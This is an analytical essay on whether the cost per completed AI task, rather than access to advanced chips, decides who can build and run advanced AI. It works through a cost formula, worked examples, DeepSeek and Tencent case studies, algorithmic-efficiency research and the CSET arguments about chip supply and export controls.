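# Does cost per task determine who can field advanced AI?

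## What the question is, and how the cost of a completed task is calculated

Advanced AI models, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, run on specialised processors called AI chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026. The American company Nvidia designed about half of them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. Chips designed in the same period form a hardware generation, such as Nvidia's Hopper or its successor Blackwell, and newer generations do more computation per dollar and per watt. Demand for chips exceeds supply, and the United States restricts sales of the better ones to China.

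Analysts disagree about what this means for the spread of AI. Some think better chips only make AI cheaper, so any state, company or group willing to pay enough per completed task can have it. Others think the generation and number of chips set a limit that more spending cannot overcome. Still others think permission from governments and the companies that own the models determines who can have it.

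### The claim and its two halves

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025), a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, stated the cost view most briefly, writing that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI". Weaker chips have lower performance, so a developer using them needs more chips, and pays more, to get the same result.

Kumar was writing about China, but the claim can be applied to any actor. It is that every level of AI performance has a finite cost per completed task, that chip generation affects access only by changing this cost, and that anyone who will pay it for as many tasks as they want done can have that performance. A completed task is a piece of work done successfully, such as repairing a software fault. Its cost is the expected total spending on it, including failed attempts and checking the results.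 The claim is false if an actor has enough money to pay this cost but still cannot get the performance.

Training a model and running it have quite different economics, but Kumar's article treats them together, as the chips that models need "to build and run". Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer pays for it before the model does any tasks, and a project at the frontier, meaning the best performance reached by any model at the time, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, and the operator pays each time the model runs. An operator can start with a few chips and add more as the number of tasks grows.

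There are two claims here. The first is that anyone willing to pay can build an advanced model, and the second is that anyone willing to pay can run one at scale. An actor may be able to do one but not the other. Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model without having trained it. Conversely, a developer might manage to get enough chips to train a model over several months but not enough to serve it to a large public.

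### Who wants advanced AI, and how advanced

Besides wealth, the actors differ in what they will pay per task, how many tasks they need, and how easily they can get a model. A firm will usually run a model only if the task earns more than it costs. A state may pay many times the commercial cost for military or intelligence work, but it may also want an enormous number of tasks done, and other states may refuse to sell to it. Small groups, from academic laboratories to criminal gangs, have little money and often need few tasks, so the cost per task may matter less to them than the cost of getting a model.

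*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sorts actors by their budget for computation instead. It distinguishes large compute investors, who spend to advance the frontier, from secondary actors, who invest significant sums without trying to lead, and compute-limited actors, such as individuals and academic researchers. These groups don't match the legal categories, since a poor state can be compute-limited and the paper's examples of large investors are companies such as OpenAI. Budget is the better guide for a question about cost, though it doesn't account for whether anyone will sell to the actor.

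"Advanced AI" can also mean either a fixed capability, which is a constant level of performance whose cost is tracked over the years, or the frontier, which moves. Pilz and colleagues model the difference with two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Both conversions improve with time, so a given level of performance requires less investment (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

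Their examples show how much the two meanings can differ. Training a model to classify images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. But GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million. Matching GPT-3 became cheaper every year, while building the best model became more expensive. The cost view is much easier to defend for a fixed capability, because the cost of the best model depends partly on what the richest competitors choose to spend.

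### From the price of a chip to the cost of a task

The calculation starts with one chip for one hour. Say that the chip costs K dollars and works H hours in its life, where H is its years of service times 8,760 hours times the share of the time in which it is busy. It draws w kilowatts, at e dollars per kilowatt-hour. Then

cost per hour = K/H + w × e.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. If the chip processes r tokens an hour, dividing the hourly cost by r gives the cost per token. If an attempt at the task takes t tokens, multiplying by t gives the cost per attempt, a:

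a = t × (K/H + w × e) / r.

Somebody or something has to check each result, at a cost v per attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the operator needs 1/p attempts on average, and so pays (a + v)/p for each success. Whoever developed the model also has the development cost F to recover, training included, and can spread it over the N tasks that the model completes in its life. Altogether:

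cost per completed task = (a + v)/p + F/N.

The choice of chip affects three terms in this formula, K, w and r, and the cost of a task depends on all three together. A buyer who compared only K would have chosen Nvidia's P100 of 2016 over its H100 of 2022, which cost six times as much but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures.

For simplicity, the hourly cost leaves out servers, networking, cooling, buildings and staff, but adding them would not change what follows. The formula also uses a single token rate, though a more careful calculation would use two because a model reads input faster than it writes output. F covers more than chips, since computing hardware and computing time account for only 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

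A more serious condition is that r must be above zero. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) derived a similar formula in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* for engineering offices that run models on their own equipment. They point out that a model cannot run at all on a device if it does not fit in the device's memory. Operators can spread a model over several devices or into slower memory, but it then runs more slowly.

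*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) is the formal source for dividing by the success rate. It adapts the economist Michael Farrell's 1957 theory of productive efficiency, treating a model as a producer that sometimes turns out a defective product. The cost-of-pass for a given model and problem is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer. The "frontier cost-of-pass" is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert, whom the paper assumes to be nearly always right. The paper's experiments count only the cost of tokens, but an appendix explains how to add checking, tools and a share of fixed costs such as training and hardware. With checking and fixed costs included, the measure becomes the formula above.

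Under this definition, a model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass. Paying for more attempts won't help, and the actor needs a better model. The claim that every performance has a finite price therefore holds only if the actor has access to a model that can do the task at least occasionally. An actor who can run models but can't build or obtain the best ones may lack such a model for the tasks it cares about most.

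### When 1/p is the right number of attempts

Let M be the expected number of attempts needed to complete a task, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The operator always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p, that attempt fails, and the operator starts over and can expect to make M more. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. On average, a task takes two attempts at a success rate of one half and ten at a success rate of one tenth.

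This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever has happened before. That can hold for a single task when the attempts are independent. It fails when an average success rate is applied to a mix of easy and hard tasks, because the easy ones drop out early. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9, half have 0.1, and each attempt costs c. One attempt at each task completes half of them, at 2c per completion. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, so retrying them once raises completion only to 59 per cent, and the cost per completion rises to about 2.5c. If every task had a success rate of 0.5, the second round would raise completion to 75 per cent and the cost would stay at 2c. Finishing every task in the mixed batch would take 5.6 attempts per task on average, nearly three times the two that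 the average success rate suggests.

The effect is also large in recorded data. Huang replayed four recorded runs by one coding agent on each of 500 programming tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7 to 70.0 per cent and nearly doubled the cost per completed task, from about $0.70 to $1.32. The remedy is to apply the formula to each task, or each class of similar tasks, and then average the results, as Erol and colleagues do.

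Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent programs on one software task, the median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. Li and colleagues account for this difference by costing the two separately, so that a completed task costs one passing run plus (1 − p)/p failing runs, where p is the pass rate. This equals a/p if a is the average cost of all runs, both passing and failing. If the medians above were averages and half of the runs failed, each completed task would consume about 263,000 input tokens, whereas a calculation from the successful runs alone would give 163,000. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* leaves failures out of its cost figures because an average of the two describes neither. That is sensible for comparing software, but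 a calculation of who can afford AI has to include failures, since the operator pays for them.

The operator must also know when an attempt has failed. Li and colleagues say that their expression does not cover a wrong result that somebody accepts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an experiment in asking a model the same question many times, shows how much this matters. With a small model and a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 answers to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. But two common ways of picking the right answer without a key, a vote among the answers and a score from another model, stopped improving at around 100 answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) says more generally that extra samples make a useful answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, and that recognising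 it takes a further signal, such as a software test or a proof checker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in ten is right, and that a poor checker passes every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so almost a third of the accepted work is bad. Buying more attempts doesn't change that fraction. Only a better model or a better checker lowers it, and checking has its own cost. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats both the cost of a check and the chance of catching a failure as dependent on the effort put into checking. So v is partly a choice, and an actor who spends less on checking misses more errors.

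Leaving out v can make the measure meaningless. Erol and colleagues show this problem in their own framework. They had a very cheap model guess at random on multiple-choice science questions, and it was right about a quarter of the time. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021 a question, against $8.07 for the best real contender, which includes the cost of a human expert for questions the model could not solve more cheaply. The guesser is useless because nobody can tell which of its answers are right without checking them. If each check costs $5, the formula puts the cost of a right answer from the guesser at $20.

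### Cost and price

The formula gives the cost to whoever owns the chips. Most users of AI never see that cost. They send requests to a provider's model over the internet and pay a price per token, which may include a profit and a share of F, or may be below cost while the provider is trying to win customers. Erol and colleagues use such prices, which is correct for a customer because the provider's price is the customer's cost.

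It is a mistake to treat a provider's price as evidence of what AI would cost an actor running its own chips. The provider may have cut its price because computation became cheaper, or because competition forced it to accept a thinner margin. Only cheaper computation would also reduce the other actor's costs.

Comparisons of chip prices have the same problem. Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI had to use what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for its chips. Part of the gap is therefore Nvidia's profit, and Epoch AI warns that the comparison favors Google's chip.

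### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A new chip costs $40,000, draws 1.5 kilowatts and processes 20 million tokens an hour. An old one costs $15,000, draws 1 kilowatt and processes 5 million tokens an hour. Each lasts four years and runs 70 per cent of the time, for a total of 24,528 hours. Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Both chips run the same model. Each attempt at a task uses 2 million tokens, and half of the attempts succeed. The calculation excludes development cost for now.

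| | New chip | Old chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip cost per working hour | $1.63 | $0.61 |
| Electricity per working hour | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.088 | $0.138 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.18 | $0.28 |
| Cost per completed task, checking free | $0.35 | $0.55 |
| Cost per completed task, $5 of checking per attempt | $10.35 | $10.55 |
| Chips for a billion completed tasks a year | about 33,000 | about 130,000 |

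If checking is free, work on the old chip costs 58 per cent more. If checking each attempt costs $5, which pays for a few minutes of a skilled person's time, the difference shrinks to 2 per cent, because computation is then a small part of the total cost, even though the old chip is no faster.

The two invented chips may be too similar. The new one processes 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar of purchase price as the old one, whereas Epoch AI estimates a ratio of 2.3 for the GB300 against the H100, although that figure comes from specification sheets and real workloads can differ from it considerably. At a ratio of 2.3, a completed task costs $10.82 on the old chip, still less than 5 per cent more than on the new one. Even an actor who had to pay ten times the normal price for old chips, say through smugglers, would complete the task for about $15. So the cost view holds even under quite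 unfavourable assumptions when checking is expensive. But if a program can check results for almost nothing, as with much software, almost the full cost difference between chip generations carries over to the completed task.

The success rate affects the cost of a completed task more than the chip does, because it divides the cost of checking as well as the cost of computation. If the owner of the old chips had a better model, one that succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts, the task would cost $6.60, compared with $10.35 on the new chips with the weaker model. *Vero* (2026), which tested agents that write software with proofs of its correctness, found a similar result in practice. The agent that spent the most in total had the lowest cost per completed project. Access to good models therefore lowers the cost of a task more than access to good chips does, which again raises the question of who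 can build those models.

F/N spreads the development cost, F, over the number of tasks completed, N. If development cost a billion dollars, again an invented figure, a developer whose model completes a billion tasks would add $1 to the cost of each. A group that wanted only 10,000 tasks would add $100,000 to each, and would be far better off renting a model or downloading an open-weight one. The developer also needs all of F, and the chips to spend it on, before the first task, so F/N describes how a developer recovers the money but not whether it could have trained the model at all.

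The cost per task does not show the figures in the last row of the table. A billion completed tasks a year means two billion attempts and 4 quadrillion tokens. At 70 per cent use, a new chip processes about 123 billion tokens a year and an old one about 31 billion, so the work would take about 33,000 new chips or 130,000 old ones. The old chips would cost roughly $2.0 billion to buy, against $1.3 billion for the new ones, and at full load they would draw 130 megawatts, against 49. None of these amounts would be prohibitive for a large state. But the cost per task does not indicate whether anyone will sell the state 130,000 chips or whether its own factories can make them.

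The formula cannot account for chips that nobody will sell. A defender of the cost view could reply that scarcity is only a higher price, and that K should be whatever it takes to outbid the other buyers, but that works only if someone will sell at some price. If an actor can get only 30,000 old chips, it will complete about 230 million tasks a year with the model in the example, whether it is prepared to pay $10 or $10,000 per task. With the better model it would complete about 370 million. An actor could also run short of people to do the checks. If each check takes a person six minutes, two billion checks a year would occupy about 110,000 people full-time.

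## The case that cost decides

In his article, Kumar opposes American export controls, which ban sales of advanced chips abroad or require licenses for them. Defenders of the controls assume that China cannot succeed in AI without those chips. Kumar disagrees, and nearly all his reasons are about cost. He gives no figures, so evidence for and against his argument has to come from other work.

### Kumar's argument

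The argument starts from the premise that a developer without advanced chips can substitute a larger number of weaker ones. This takes more power, but China is adding to its power supply much faster than the United States, so Kumar expects Chinese data centres to get the electricity they need.

Savings elsewhere can then offset the cost of the extra chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that clever software can greatly reduce the number of chips a model needs, and because China publishes its models, its developers can draw on the best methods available. China is also strong in packaging chips and connecting them, which both affect how fast a whole system runs. Kumar says Huawei's newest clusters are more powerful than any Nvidia system, although Huawei's chips are not the most advanced.

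Chips are also only one of the costs, alongside engineering, data, software licences, regulation, energy and infrastructure, and he thinks China has a considerable advantage in these other costs. China will absorb whatever extra cost remains, especially for military and strategic systems, because it expects scale and manufacturing strength to bring later costs down. Many uses of AI also do not need the best models. Network security, facial recognition, medical imaging, driver assistance, logistics and robotics can use much simpler ones, which China can build and run on its own chips.

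If this is right, denying China a generation of chips makes its AI more expensive but does not prevent it from having AI. Kumar grants that the controls raise China's development costs, "however small" the increase, but he thinks that lost sales, Chinese retaliation and the growth of a rival chip industry cost the United States more. However, his reasons do not hold equally well for building models and for running them.

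### Using more chips instead of better ones

In the example above, one new chip at $40,000 did the work of four old ones at $15,000 each. If the same ratio held in training, a run that needed 20,000 new chips would need 80,000 old ones, and the chips would cost $1.2 billion instead of $0.8 billion. A rich state or company could pay the extra 50 per cent.

The old chips would probably do worse than that. Developers have to split a large model across many chips, which keep exchanging results during training. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), which mostly supports Kumar's side, notes that this communication can slow training drastically. If it slowed the old chips by a fifth and the new ones not at all, the run would need 100,000 old chips, for $1.5 billion. Running a finished model is easier because an operator can put separate copies on separate groups of chips and give each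 copy different tasks, so the slowdown does not grow with the number of groups. It is therefore safer to assume that more old chips can replace new ones for running models than for training them.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will sell 100,000 old chips at $15,000 each. An order of that size could push up the price, and in a shortage there may be no seller. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but the complaint would be odd if DeepSeek could have just bought more of the older chips. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those of Sora, OpenAI's video generator,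 but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long because it lacked computing power. This case is weaker evidence, since the laboratory may also have lacked money.

Cheap electricity lowers the cost only slightly. In the worked example, electricity made up about 12 per cent of the old chip's hourly cost, so halving the price of power would save about 6 per cent. A fast-growing power supply benefits China mainly by letting it connect more chips, which helps only if it can get them. Similarly, we can't infer from the speed of one Huawei cluster how many Huawei can build.

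### Using software instead of hardware

The best early evidence that software can make up for weaker chips came from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. In November 2024 it released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that matched or beat leading open models on several standard tests. According to Tencent's documentation, it trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip that complied with American export limits.

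Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code on its own. The scripts call a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in its Ampere generation, and switch on a form of direct memory transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. Only a few chips fit all three, but the code is consistent with an H20 as well as with the export-controlled A100 or H100. Detailed network settings suggest that Tencent used its own machines, because cloud providers rarely let customers adjust them.

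Tencent got this much out of the H20 with methods that other developers also use. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Training in 16-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times as fast as training in 32-bit numbers, at least on an A100. Tencent also used a Microsoft library to spread the model's data efficiently over many chips. The H20 itself has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the usual H100. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can overcome any export rule based on hardware thresholds.

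That goes further than their evidence. The paper doesn't report how many H20s Tencent used, for how long or at what cost, so it shows that training on them was possible but not that it was cheap. The software also works on H100s, so it lowers costs for both sides without closing the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues, citing a trade-press article, put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the chip's legal status. The rules restrict even the A100, from the generation before the H100, for its arithmetic speed, so the H20 must be slower at arithmetic than an A100. That makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also suggests a higher training cost.

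Much of the same paper describes how Chinese firms got the restricted chips. Tencent used A100s for an image model, and a team that had worked on a Tencent video-game project reported using eight H100s. Other firms stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, bought them through intermediaries or subsidiaries, or rented them from cloud companies. Gupta and colleagues may be right that this is further proof that the controls fail, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim about software. Firms would not go to such trouble to get better chips if software made up for using worse ones.

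DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows the size of the saving more clearly. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip than the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, according to figures Sanderson and colleagues collected. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost $5.6 million and Meta's $62 million. If each run had lasted two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 1,900 chips and Meta about 21,000.

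Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it leaves out all the experiments before the final run. Even so, the saving is not surprising. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the model used about a tenth of the computation of comparable ones, which fits a long-running trend of developers needing less computation for the same performance. The article also argues that such progress may lead companies to spend more on computing, because each chip becomes more valuable. That would hurt anyone hoping to buy many older chips at a steady price.

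Yi-Lightning, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was reportedly even cheaper. The company's founder said that training it cost $3 million, compared with an estimated $80–100 million for GPT-4, and Hampton reports that it needed only a couple of thousand chips. In December 2024 it tied for seventh place in a ranking based on users' votes. A single ranking and a founder's word are weak evidence, but if the figure is even roughly right, many firms could afford to match a model that had led the field the year before.

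### Savings that need many chips

Kumar assumes that a developer with few chips can use software savings as well as anyone else. Researchers have tested this with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C₁ units of computation to reach a given performance and the new method needs C₂, then

compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₂.

A gain of 2 means that the new method does the job with half the computation. Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if its gain is similar at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until the developer uses a lot of computation. They tested six methods or combinations by adding them to small language models of two sizes, each trained for 50,000 steps:

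| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values in the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves data in memory more efficiently) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model writes) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
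| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention barely changes the number of operations, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Sanderson and colleagues class the first three methods as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. The results only partly support this. When the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain of the three supposedly independent methods fell by almost half, and the two dependent ones only stopped doing harm. It is impossible to say how these trends would continue, because the tests used two small models and neither was trained to completion.

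The largest gains reported in the paper come from earlier publications. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, matched the best older translation systems with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the computation. Mixture-of-experts designs gained a factor of 7 to 11. Sanderson and colleagues count both as compute-dependent. One of them, Josephson, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that such advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain so far. He concludes that export controls will slow progress without stopping it.

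A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the copy of Josephson's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that researchers had first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in tiny experiments, each equivalent to about an hour on one H100. Frontier training runs are about ten million times larger. The commenter added that multi-query attention is supposed to make models cheaper to run, which the training experiments did not measure. These are good objections to the idea that only rich laboratories can discover important methods, but they don't show that a poor laboratory gets the full benefit of those methods once it knows about them. Chips also still matter for research. Someone replying in the same discussion guessed that with a fifth of the computation, the same researchers would make progress about half as fast.

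Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested more model sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending this trend to the amount of computation typical of a notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain for an early version of the transformer. The total gain rises to 3,360-fold with a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, and several smaller improvements.

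Measured in doublings, the transformer and the rule for dividing computation account for 88 per cent of this total. The smaller improvements together gain less than a factor of 10, and they overlap. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains of all the changes the team tested, including the transformer, predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combination achieved 7.9. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain could be as low as a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that a decade of Moore's law would bring. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones.

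Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, responded to an earlier version of this paper in February 2026, speaking for himself rather than the organisation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts that gains probably depend on scale but doubts the numbers, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions extend to 10²³. He also thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He notes that models improved over the previous year although training computation hardly grew, which gains that depend on scale can't easily explain. He guesses that the computation needed for a given performance falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

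Ho's point about data supports the view that cost decides. A developer with few chips can still buy or prepare better data, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). One of Ho's examples is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the capability of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. But somebody has to build the stronger model first, and the developer needs access to it.

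Even if the gains depend on scale, progress without more chips would slow but not stop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' earlier, higher figures to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while developers were also adding computation, and would have doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. However, nearly all the progress at that fixed scale came from the transformer, and there is no guarantee of another advance of that size.

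All this makes DeepSeek a less general example than Kumar suggests. Its mixture-of-experts design is among the methods that bring gains at large scale, and DeepSeek could benefit from it because the company already had many chips. An actor with twenty chips couldn't have trained that model, however good its programmers were. More actors can benefit from software savings in running models. In its inventor's 2019 test, multi-query attention cut the time to write a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model built with such a method gets the benefit without training anything.

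### The rest of the bill, and who can pay it

Chips are only part of the cost of AI, but they are a large part of the cost of building models. If computation is 58 per cent of the budget, the middle of Epoch AI's range for leading AI companies, and older chips double its cost, the total rises from 100 to 158. Even if engineers, data and everything else were free, it would still be 116. In general, if computation is a share s of the budget, savings elsewhere cannot offset an increase in its cost by a factor of more than 1/s, here about 1.7. The 58 per cent probably includes some power and buildings, which come with rented computing time, so the limit for chips alone is somewhat higher. Chips can be a much smaller part of the cost of running models, because checking can cost much more than computation, as it did in the worked example.

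A state may be willing to pay the difference, but it also needs the money. This is a small problem for running models, since an intelligence agency that wants 10,000 tasks done would hardly notice a price of $15 each instead of $10. But only a few governments and companies have the budget to build models at the frontier. Even China's commercial developers have far less income to draw on than their American rivals. Its six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026). The state, or the other businesses of the firms' parent groups, would therefore have to pay most of the surcharge. Kumar's premise is plausible for China, the only country he discusses, but most states and nearly all private groups could not afford to do this.

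### Uses that need no frontier model

Kumar's point about simple models is probably his safest. It applies to building them as well as running them, since a developer with ordinary chips can train a face-recognition system from scratch. However, it shows only that many useful things don't require advanced AI, not that advanced AI is affordable. He adds that a collection of simple models may replace an advanced one even in harder applications, but he doesn't name the work he relies on.

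He also saw signs that the benefits of the best models were levelling off, which would make having them less important. That has not held up well. Ho found that the best models were still improving in February 2026, and in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra took first place on the organisation's index of capabilities. But Ho also observed that models improved with little growth in training computation, which gives some support to Kumar's guess that future models may need fewer chips.

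Hampton suggests that the success of chip controls depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a certain level, cheaper training weakens the controls every year, and a surcharge only delays China. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, cheaply matching the best model of two years ago doesn't help China. To catch up, it would have to pay the surcharge on a frontier model and find the chips to train one.

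## The case that chips decide

The case that chips decide who can field advanced AI also began with cost. Khan and Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave an early full statement of it in their April 2020 report, *AI Chips*. They wrote that it was "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips, because doing the same work with older AI chips or general-purpose processors could cost "tens to thousands of times more".

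*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), a companion brief, separates the two comparisons combined in this wide range. Chips specialised for AI were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary processors, because they do many calculations in parallel and use less precise numbers. Chips from modern factories were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, over a working life of three years. Multiplying the two gives 100 to 10,000. Anyone who wants advanced AI already uses AI chips, so the comparison with ordinary processors matters little today, and the relevant figure is the factor of at least ten between modern and older chips.

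"Virtually impossible" therefore meant very expensive. In 2020 a leading model could cost $100 million to train, and a tenfold surcharge would have raised that to $1 billion, more than almost anyone would have paid. But the think tank CNAS (2026) reports that five American technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it for AI. A surcharge that was prohibitive in 2020 might be affordable now, although frontier models have also become much more expensive.

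### Production, design, packaging and energy

Khan and Mann's cost model compares chips by process node, the manufacturing technology that chipmakers name in nanometres. It adds up the costs of production, design, packaging (with assembly and testing) and the electricity the chip uses in operation. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives the production figures for a large hypothetical chip in 2020. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. The last row is one price divided by the other.

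| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Factory price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Factory price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

The newest wafer costs about four times as much as the oldest but yields six times as many chips, presumably because smaller transistors fit the same circuits into less silicon. The oldest chip costs only 39 per cent more to produce than the newest, and the 7-nanometre chip is the cheapest. These differences are too small to explain a tenfold gap, which Khan and Mann attribute to energy.

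Larger transistors use more energy for each operation. A current AI chip draws about 1 kilowatt at full load, according to Epoch AI. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $2,100 of electricity in three years, nine times the factory price of the 5-nanometre chip. Chips drew less in 2020, but even at a third of a kilowatt, the electricity would cost three times as much as production. When electricity is most of the total cost, an old chip that uses ten times the energy costs nearly ten times as much overall.

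Buteau relays a higher estimate in *Compute is not a commodity*, a blog post about a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu. According to that estimate, leading-node AI chips are roughly 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones, counting both production and operation. Buteau warns that the number depends on the assumed chip design, electricity price and rate of use. Khan and Mann's summary gives "at least an order of magnitude", which agrees with Khan's factor of ten and is the safer figure to attribute to CSET.

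Even the factor of ten depends on whose costs the model describes. Almost nobody buys an AI chip at the factory price, which leaves out memory, design, packaging and the designer's profit. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, reportedly sells for around $53,000, and three years of electricity at 1 kilowatt would add 4 per cent to that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts energy at an average of 9 per cent of the combined hardware and energy cost of the computers that trained frontier models. AI chips account for 44 per cent, the rest of the servers for 29 and the network between servers for 17.

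Suppose that old chips cost the same to buy for a given amount of work but used ten times the energy. If energy was originally 9 per cent of the total cost, the total would rise from 100 to 181, less than double. Energy use would have to rise about a hundredfold to make the total ten times as high. CSET's model therefore fits a state that makes its own chips near cost much better than it fits a customer of Nvidia.

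Newer nodes also save less energy than a factor of ten suggests. TechSpot reports that a 5-nanometre chip uses 30 per cent less power than a 7-nanometre chip at the same speed. Cutting energy use tenfold would take six or seven steps of that size. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for generating text, compares a 45-nanometre process with a much newer one. It reports that the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, for reaching a small memory on the chip by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, and for driving a signal along a wire by a factor of less than 2. Reaching external memory over a conventional connection took as much energy as before. Much of the energy used to generate text goes to moving data, so a newer node saves proportionally less energy overall than it does on arithmetic.

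Energy can still limit an actor with plenty of money if the local grid cannot deliver more power. A site with enough power for 100,000 new chips would support far less computation on chips that use several times as much energy per operation. This argument is weaker for China, which has several times the electricity generation capacity of the United States.

### When no offer brings more chips

If older hardware only costs more, Kumar can accept every number in the CSET model and answer that China will pay. A better case for chips as the deciding factor is that the number available is limited. The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Their high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An early CSET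 memo pointed out that only the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential lithography equipment even for much older nodes, and that together with the United States they could keep China dependent on imported chips.

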